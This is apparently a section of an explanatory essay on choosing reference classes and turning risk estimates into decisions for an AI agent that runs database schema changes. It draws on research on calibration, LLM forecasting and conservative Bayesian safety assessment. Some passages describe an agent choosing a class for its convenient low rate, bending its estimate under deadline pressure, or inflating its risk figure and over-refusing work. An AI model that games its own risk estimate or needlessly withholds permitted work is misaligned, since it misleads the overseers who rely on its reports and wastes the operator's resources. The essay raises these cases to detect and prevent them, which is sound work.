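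In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8, meaning an 80% risk, to equal numbers of people in eight groups defined by race, age and sex. The score is calibrated by race and by age, so 80% of the white people who receive it have the outcome, as do 80% of the 20-year-olds. But only 67.5% of the women with a score of 8 have the outcome, compared with 92.5% of the men. Emily, who also scores 8, is a white 20-year-old woman, and 70% of the people in that group with her score have the outcome. Anyone who reads her score faces the reference class problem again, because they have to choose between 80%, 67.5% and 70%.

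Hu argues that adding more groups doesn't fully solve this, because only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group. For any other predictor, one can form a group from the people it gets wrong. That proof relies on a group chosen by its members' outcomes, like the class of Flint and the dachshunds that die young, and Thorn's test would exclude such a group. But Hu's objection doesn't depend on the proof, because sex is an ordinary attribute and the score in the example isn't calibrated within each sex.

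Hu accepts that multicalibration can make predictions more accurate, but objects to treating calibration within a few chosen groups as proof that a score is right for the individual. Likewise, if a vendor says its outage model is calibrated for each type of change, the agent should still ask about the customer, the hour and the software version.

### How many cases stand behind one prediction

A prediction of 4% looks the same whether it rests on thousands of similar cases or on three. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, propose reporting the difference. For a predicted risk *p*,

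effective sample size = *p*(1 − *p*) / (variance of the prediction).

The variance measures how much the prediction would vary across models trained on different samples from the same population. The formula gives the number of similar cases whose plain average would be as uncertain as the prediction. Kish's effective sample size, which measures the loss from unequal weights, is a different quantity. To estimate the variance, the researchers used a fitted model to generate 200 artificial sets of outcomes, retrained the model on each, and compared the resulting predictions.

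They applied this to 23,034 American heart attack patients, using five kinds of model to predict death within 30 days. The models had the same candidate predictors and nearly the same AUC on 17,796 patients from other countries, between 0.82 and 0.83. Their effective sample sizes were very different:

| Model | Median | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
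| Elastic net (a regression that shrinks weak effects) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (trees that correct earlier trees) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

For a patient with a predicted risk of 7%, an effective sample size of 2,532 gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. A size of 353 gives 1.4 points, and a size of 4 gives about 13, which makes the prediction nearly useless for that patient. The usual measures of accuracy did not detect this.

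The random forest's result may reflect its settings as much as random forests in general, because the researchers used the software's defaults for it but tuned the other machine learning models. In simulations, their method was accurate for the two regressions and slightly less accurate for the other three models.

A large effective sample size doesn't always mean that an estimate is reliable, because the calculation assumes that the model is correct, including about which cases are similar. The logistic regression's estimate of 4.3% for the agent's job has an effective sample size of about 120, although the record holds only 25 schema changes on this customer's system. The effective sample size is larger because the regression assumes that the customer's effect is the same for every type of change. The decision tree's estimate of 2% has an effective sample size of about 900 and looks far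 more certain, but only because the tree treats all off-peak schema changes as alike, regardless of the customer.

Effective sample size measures how thin the data is within the class the model chose, so the agent should treat a low value as a warning. A high value doesn't rule out a poorly chosen class or a shift in the population, because all 200 artificial data sets come from the same model of the old population.

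### Learning a class for one case

An algorithm can search for a reference class that suits a single case, instead of training one model for everyone. In *Personalized Prediction by Learning Halfspace Reference Classes under Well-Behaved Distribution* (Huang and Juba, 2025), the algorithm takes past cases and the features of one new case, then looks for a population that contains the new case and a simple rule that predicts well within that population. The rule uses only a few features, typically about two, so a doctor can see both the comparison group and the reason for the prediction.

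Huang and Juba keep the search manageable by considering only populations on one side of a flat boundary through the origin of the feature space. If the data are centred there, such a population contains about half of all cases, so it is far broader than "schema changes on this customer's system". They also need assumptions about how the features are distributed, because earlier work showed that without them no efficient algorithm can learn even classes defined by a list of required attributes, such as "schema change, off-peak and large table".

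On several standard medical data sets, the method was generally much more accurate than a single simple rule for everyone, and about as accurate as ordinary logistic regression. Its theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. If the best available combination of class and rule has an error rate of *e*, the method's error is at most a constant times the fourth root of *e*. When *e* is 1%, the fourth root is about 32%, so the guarantee is of little use for risks near the agent's threshold.

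Searching for the class with the fewest errors carries the same danger as trying irrelevant attributes until one yields a class with no outages. Huang and Juba note that each permitted class must contain a minimum share of the population, which rules out the smallest classes. An agent that used such a method would also need to test the chosen class on fresh cases, because the data used to select a class can't give an unbiased rate for it.

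### Language models

A language model can name its reference class. Asked about the database job, it might write that 3% of schema changes cause outages, then adjust that figure for the job. This makes the choice easier to inspect than in a neural network trained on the log, though the estimate may not actually come from the class the model names.

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking for base rates improves forecasts. They gave four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B) 100 yes-or-no questions about events at the end of that year, after the models' training data ended. They asked each question with 38 prompts. In the control prompt, they asked only for a probability. In "Base Rate First", they also asked for "the historical frequency of similar events"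 and told the model to adjust from there.

The models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, not far below the 0.25 that anyone gets by always answering 50%. Negative figures in the table are improvements on the control:

| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Base Rate First | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Multiple Reference Classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
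| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 |

In the main analysis, which accounted for differences in question difficulty and model skill, no prompt significantly improved forecasts after correction for the number of prompts. The simpler analysis, which treated forecasts as independent, showed small benefits from the first two prompts in the table. The prompt for several reference classes had no significant effect in either analysis. The prompt for Bayesian reasoning made forecasts worse in both, perhaps because it made them more extreme. These forecasts averaged 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the control.

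A second experiment added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tested combinations of the more promising prompts. Combining the Base Rate First prompt with step-by-step reasoning made no difference to the score in the main analysis, and no combination was significantly better than the control.

The models decided for themselves what counted as "similar", and these scores don't show which classes they chose. A forecast can fail because the class is poor, because the model misremembers the rate, or because it adjusts too far. The models are also two years old, so the size of the effects may be different for current ones.

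Research on base-rate neglect, which is giving too little weight to how common something is when there is also specific evidence about a case, removes some of this uncertainty by supplying the rate. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 made this error about as often as people do. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) ran five experiments with more than 5,000 trials on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models came close to human performance, though their reasoning was more rigid. They also condemned a hypothetical person who had used Bayes' rule as they had, and did so more than people do. If current models share that tendency, the company should be careful about having one agent review another's use of base rates.

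*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One experiment had 20 scenarios, each with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% and two levels of test accuracy. If the base rate is 1% and a test detects 90% of true cases but flags 10% of the others, the correct probability after a positive result is 8.3%. In preliminary screening, models came close to the best possible performance on base-rate problems like this.

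The form of the request still mattered. In a later experiment, asking for a short worked calculation brought the error close to its minimum. Asking for several estimates with a weight for each raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. An increase of that size could easily reverse the decision of an agent with a 4% threshold, so the company should ask for the calculation rather than weighted estimates.

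None of these experiments isolates the choice of reference class. Schoenegger and colleagues left the class open but scored only the final forecast, while Jhang supplied the base rate, so the model had no class to choose. The questions also concerned outside events and invented scenarios, whereas the agent must estimate the risk of something it is about to do and may be under pressure to finish.

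Researchers could test how a model chooses a reference class by giving it all six rates from the company's table and asking for a class, a reason and an estimate. They could then swap the rates of two classes without changing their descriptions. A model that chooses by relevance should keep its class and change its estimate, while one that favours a convenient answer would tend to follow the lower rate. Adding a class such as "changes with an even ticket number", with no outages, would test whether an irrelevant attribute can sway the model. Repeating the trials with a deadline would show whether pressure changes the choice.

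The same method can check whether a model's estimate is based on its stated reference class. If the stated class is schema changes, researchers can raise the rate for schema changes in the table from 3% to 6% and run the model again. If the estimate stays the same, it is based on something else.

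## Turning the estimate into a decision

In the invented database example, the agent's 4% threshold is the expected loss from handing the job to an engineer (4 units) divided by the loss from an outage (100 units). The expected loss from handing over has to include delay and any outages the engineer causes. If the 4 units covered only the engineer's time, and engineers caused outages in 1% of these jobs, the full expected loss would be 5 units and the threshold would be 5%.

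The estimates from the earlier steps fall on both sides of the 4% line:

| Estimate | Source | Action | Does it survive the earlier steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All changes | Go ahead | No, because schema changes fail three times as often |
| 3% | All schema changes | Go ahead | Only as a starting point, because it ignores the customer and the hour |
| 3.6% | Blend with the customer's record discounted for age | Go ahead | No, because the discount shifts weight to data that are just as old |
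| 4.3% | Blend of the customer's record and all schema changes | Call the engineer | Yes, for the old software |
| 7% | Schema changes, half of them at peak hours | Call the engineer | Only for a policy that covers many jobs |
| 12% | Schema changes at peak hours | Call the engineer | Yes, for a peak-hour job on the old software |

None of these figures accounts for the new database version. Adjusting for the doubt described earlier raises 4.3% to about 6% and 12% to about 16%, so the agent should call the engineer.

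The decision is much closer for an off-peak slot. The customer's own record raised the estimate for schema changes from 3% to 4.3%, multiplying the odds by about 1.45. If the same factor applies off-peak, the 2% rate becomes 2.9%, and allowing for doubt about the new version raises it to about 4.4%. Calling the engineer is still the better choice, but it saves only 0.4 units on average.

### When defensible classes disagree

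The simplest policy is to use one best estimate. The agent weights each candidate rate and compares the weighted average with 4%. It can ignore the spread of the rates because its expected loss depends only on that average.

A small chance that an estimate is far too low can account for most of the average risk. Strigini (2025), a software reliability researcher, considers a safety argument for a failure probability of 1 in 10 million. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the real probability is 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 1,000. An agent that is 90% sure the outage rate is 3%, but sees a 10% chance that the new version has raised it to 30%, should use 5.7%.

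Someone who doesn't trust the weights can keep the whole range and apply a worst-case rule, going ahead only if the top of the range is below the threshold. The 95% interval for all schema changes runs from 2.0% to 4.3%, and its top is above the threshold, so the agent would call the engineer. A milder rule picks the option that could turn out worse than the alternative by the smaller amount. Going ahead is 0.3 units worse than handing over if the risk is 4.3%, but handing over is 2 units worse if the risk is 2.0%, so the agent would go ahead. With these numbers, the milder rule amounts to comparing the middle of the range with the threshold.

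Both rules depend heavily on the most extreme class on the list. If a class contains only one past change and that change failed, its range reaches 100%, so anyone who wanted to block a job could add such a class.

Williamson would take the value in the interval closest to 0.5. In Wallmann's example of this rule, a sample suggests a probability of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.4, so the cautious value is 0.4. Williamson defends the choice as a way to avoid the worst expected loss. The confidence level also depends on the possible losses. If the loss from accepting a wrong interval is *a* and the loss from failing to accept a correct one is *b*, the level is *a*/(*a* + *b*). It is 95% when the first loss is 19 times the second.

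For rare events, the value closest to 50% is the top of the interval, so this rule always raises the stated risk. The estimate rises from 3% to 4.3% for all schema changes, and from 8% to 26% for schema changes on this customer's system. For all changes, it rises only from 1% to 1.1% because that record is so large, and an agent using that class would still go ahead. The rule therefore helps when a class has few cases, but does little to correct for a badly chosen class.

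The rule also isn't always cautious in the everyday sense. If the chance of harm lies between 60% and 90%, it gives 60%, the most optimistic figure in the range. With no evidence, it gives 50%, so an agent with a 4% threshold would never act.

### The cost of caution

Unnecessary caution also wastes money. The 900 off-peak schema changes on record caused 18 outages, which cost 1,800 units in total. Handing all 900 changes to engineers would have cost 3,600. The 4% threshold already reflects that an outage costs 25 times as much as handing a change to an engineer, so an agent that also inflates its risk estimate counts the cost of an outage twice.

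Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2021), in *A Battle in the Statistics Wars*, tested several methods in simulations where players bet on a coin of unknown bias after seeing small or moderate samples. Players using Williamson's method or ordinary confidence intervals did well with a low confidence level but poorly with a high one. A Bayesian player with a flat prior did about as well as the player using ordinary confidence intervals at a low level, but Bayesian players with biased priors did worse. Coin bets differ from rare, costly outages, so the best settings may not carry over. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that wider intervals lead to better decisions.

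It seems best for the agent to report its unadjusted average and put any extra caution into the loss assigned to an outage. If an outage would do more damage than usual, the company can raise that loss from 100 to 200 units, which lowers the threshold to 2%. Others can then see and challenge that judgment. Hiding the same caution in the estimate would also make the company's forecasts wrong. An agent that reported 4.3% for every schema change would lead the company to expect 43 outages in 1,000 jobs, when the record shows 30.

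### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose the agent has made some changes under the new version and none has caused an outage. The observed rate is zero, but the risk probably isn't. One way to bound it is to find the highest risk that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record. If *n* is the number of changes, this means solving

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), for small medical trials. This is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this shortcut, known as the rule of three, for samples of more than 30. After 30 clean changes, the bound is about 10%. The agent needs about 75 clean changes to be 95% confident that the risk is below 4%.

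The same guide tells reviewers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and for how long. The company's log covers only the first day after a change, so the bound applies only to that day.

The bound also isn't an estimate. Drug regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. If 3,000 people took part in the trials, the rule gives a frequency of 1 in 1,000, even for a reaction that affects 1 in 100,000. An agent that treated the bound as its estimate would stop making changes after 30 clean ones and never reach 75.

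### Carrying a clean record into new conditions

When a system enters new conditions, assessors often have a good record from the old ones and some reason to think the new ones are no worse. Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and others have developed *conservative Bayesian inference* for such cases. Assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs. This method produced the earlier worst-case bounds on the new database version.

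Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to a driverless car. Its makers are 90% sure that it is 100 times safer than human drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. After 69 million miles without a death in one city, they can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe there as a human driver. They then want to use it in a second city, and are 99% sure that it will be no more dangerous there. The least favourable prior has three possibilities:

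| Possibility | Prior probability | Chance of 69 million clean miles in the first city | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times safer than humans in both cities | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.883 |
| Just short of human safety in both | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| Almost perfect in the first city, just short of human safety in the second | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 |

The car is safe enough for the second city only in the first row. That row makes up 0.883/0.940, or 93.9%, of the total, so the makers need about 19 million clean miles in the second city to reach 95%. They would need none if they were certain that the second city was no worse. With only 80% certainty, they would need about 170 million, far more than they drove in the first city. They would need so many because they have direct grounds for trusting the car in the first city, but only the comparison between the two cities for trusting it in the second.

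More evidence from the first city helps only up to a point. The third possibility best explains a spotless record there, so as the record grows, that possibility eventually becomes more and more probable, and the mileage needed in the second city grows without limit. This seems to result from stating so few beliefs. Most engineers would add the belief that a car that is almost perfect in one city is unlikely to be mediocre in a similar one.

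*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a newer example, in which an unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter driving situations and 9% of summer ones, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse. A record of 1,000 failure-free winter situations can then replace about 120 summer ones, or roughly an eighth as many.

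The agent can't apply these results directly, because they give confidence in a bound and the agent needs an average risk. Someone who is 95% confident that the risk is at most 4% could still face an average risk of up to 8.8%, if the remaining 5% of the probability is on failure being certain. Zhao and colleagues warn that the least favourable prior for one question isn't the least favourable for another, and that using one in place of the other leads to optimistic answers.

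### Alternatives to acting or refusing

The agent often has better options than going ahead as planned or handing over. It could ask the customer to move a peak-hour job to an off-peak slot, which cuts the old-version rate from 12% to 2%. It could also prepare a quick way to undo the change. That wouldn't make an outage less likely, but if it reduced the loss from 100 units to 40, the threshold would rise to 10% and the agent could go ahead at a 6% risk.

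Another option is to look for a fact that could change the decision. In the earlier example of lock times, off-peak changes under the new version carry an average risk of 5%, so without more information the agent should pay 4 units for an engineer. If it first ran the change on a copy of the customer's tables, it could hand over only the 40% of changes with long locks and make the others itself at a 1% risk. The average cost would then be

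0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 units.

The test is therefore worth running if it costs less than 1.8 units. A fact that can't move the estimate across the threshold is worth nothing for this decision. For example, the agent gains nothing by learning whether a peak-hour risk is 11% or 13%.

It could also start small. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how quickly a clean record justifies wider use. If an assessor starts out 90% sure that a system has no dangerous fault, then after any amount of accident-free operation they can be 94% confident that five times as much further operation will also be accident-free. The 94% allows for the worst case, a fault with about a 30% chance of having already caused an accident. Such a fault could easily have stayed hidden so far but would probably appear in the longer period to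 come.

A growing fleet completes that further operation sooner. If new vehicles join at a constant rate, a further five times as much operation takes only about 1.45 times as long as the period already completed. A single accident also invalidates the argument, because it proves there is a fault.

The company couldn't honestly claim 90% confidence that schema changes under the new version never cause outages, when 3% of them did under the old one. It can still copy the gradual approach by starting with customers for whom an outage would do little harm. But those customers may have smaller databases, so their results wouldn't establish the risk for a customer with enormous tables. Bishop and colleagues make a similar point about using summer driving to predict winter accidents.

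### Learning from the agent's own record

As the agent works, it collects outcomes under the new version. However, when it decides not to go ahead, it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Cook County's courts had the same problem with the defendants they kept in jail.

This makes overestimates of risk last much longer than underestimates. An agent that underestimates a risk goes ahead and sees the outages, but one that overestimates it hands over every such job and gets no evidence that it was wrong. Suppose the off-peak risk under the new version is 2% but the agent puts it at 6%. It will lose 4 units per job instead of 2 for as long as it keeps that estimate.

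The results of jobs done by engineers can help, but an engineer may prevent an outage that the agent would have caused. A small random trial would give better evidence. The company could let the agent go ahead with one in ten jobs just above the threshold, chosen at random from those of customers who have agreed. Each trial job costs 2 units more than handing it over if the risk is really 6%, and 2 units less if it is 2%. When the agent later calculates the rate for such jobs, it should count each trial job ten times, because it stands for ten jobs.

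The division of work also distorts comparisons between the engineers and the agent. If engineers take the peak-hour jobs and the agent takes the off-peak ones, then based on the old figures, the engineers will have about six times the agent's outage rate, even if both are equally skilled. If the company moves work to quieter times to avoid the peak-hour risk, those times may become busy and the 2% rate may no longer hold.

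Zhao and colleagues describe a related problem with test cars that have a human driver on board to take over in an emergency. A drop in takeovers may not mean the car is safer, because drivers sometimes take over needlessly, sometimes miss a danger that passes by luck, and may pay less attention as the car improves. Judging companies by this number would encourage them to reduce takeovers instead of accidents. For the same reasons, the company shouldn't treat fewer handovers as evidence that its agent has become safer.

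Zhao and colleagues add that a downward trend in failures over many software versions doesn't mean every update is an improvement. The agent should therefore label each outcome with its own version and the version of the database software.

### Many copies with the same mistake

If a company runs many copies of an agent with the same model and reference class, the copies will share the same errors. Suppose 1,000 copies each make one schema change. If every change has an independent 3% risk of an outage, the company can expect 30 outages, and the total will usually be between 20 and 40. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that the risk is 2% for every change and a 10% chance that it is 12% for every change. The average risk is still 3%, but the company will have either about 20 outages or about 120.

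Each copy sees the same 3% and goes ahead, which is correct if every outage costs 100 units. But if engineers can repair only 50 databases at a time and 120 fail at once, the average outage will last longer and cost more. The company therefore has to consider the total risk, which no copy can see from its own job.

Asking more copies of the same model for an estimate doesn't help, because ten copies that all report 3% from the same record provide only one piece of evidence. The company would learn more from an engineer who knows the customer, or from a model trained on different data.

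Staggering the work limits the damage. If the company runs 50 jobs first and stops once four have caused outages, it has about an 87% chance of stopping if the risk is 12%, and about a 2% chance of stopping needlessly if the risk is 2%. These figures hold only if the first 50 jobs resemble the rest and the company waits long enough for outages to appear.

### What to disclose

The agent should write down how it reached its estimate before it knows the outcome. For an off-peak job, the note might look like this:

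| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An outage of at least five minutes within a day of the change |
| Main class | Off-peak schema changes: 18 outages in 900 (2%) |
| Dates and conditions | First and last dates of the record; old database version only |
| Adjustment for the customer | Odds multiplied by 1.45, giving 2.9%. The factor comes from the customer's 2 outages in 25, with a weight of 0.26 |
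| Adjustment for the new version | Standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, giving 4.4%; a judgment, not a measurement |
| Rejected classes | All changes (1%) and all changes on this customer's system (1.5%), because schema changes are riskier |
| Decision | Call the engineer; threshold 4% |
| What would change it | A test showing that the change locks tables only briefly |

The agent should list every reference class it tried and rejected, along with the rate each one gave. Otherwise readers can't tell whether it chose a class because it was relevant or because it gave the rate the agent wanted. The agent should also report each version of an assumption it tried and the result it gave. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) show that there are similar-sounding ways to state the belief that a new system is no worse than an old one, and that they can lead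 to quite different conclusions. They call it "unethical and dangerous" to pick the version that gives the most favourable result.

The note should go to the engineer who takes over the job, since the engineer may already know that the cause of the customer's two earlier outages has since been fixed. The company should also keep the notes searchable, so that if it later finds that a reference class was wrong, it can identify every copy that used that class and every pending job that depends on it.
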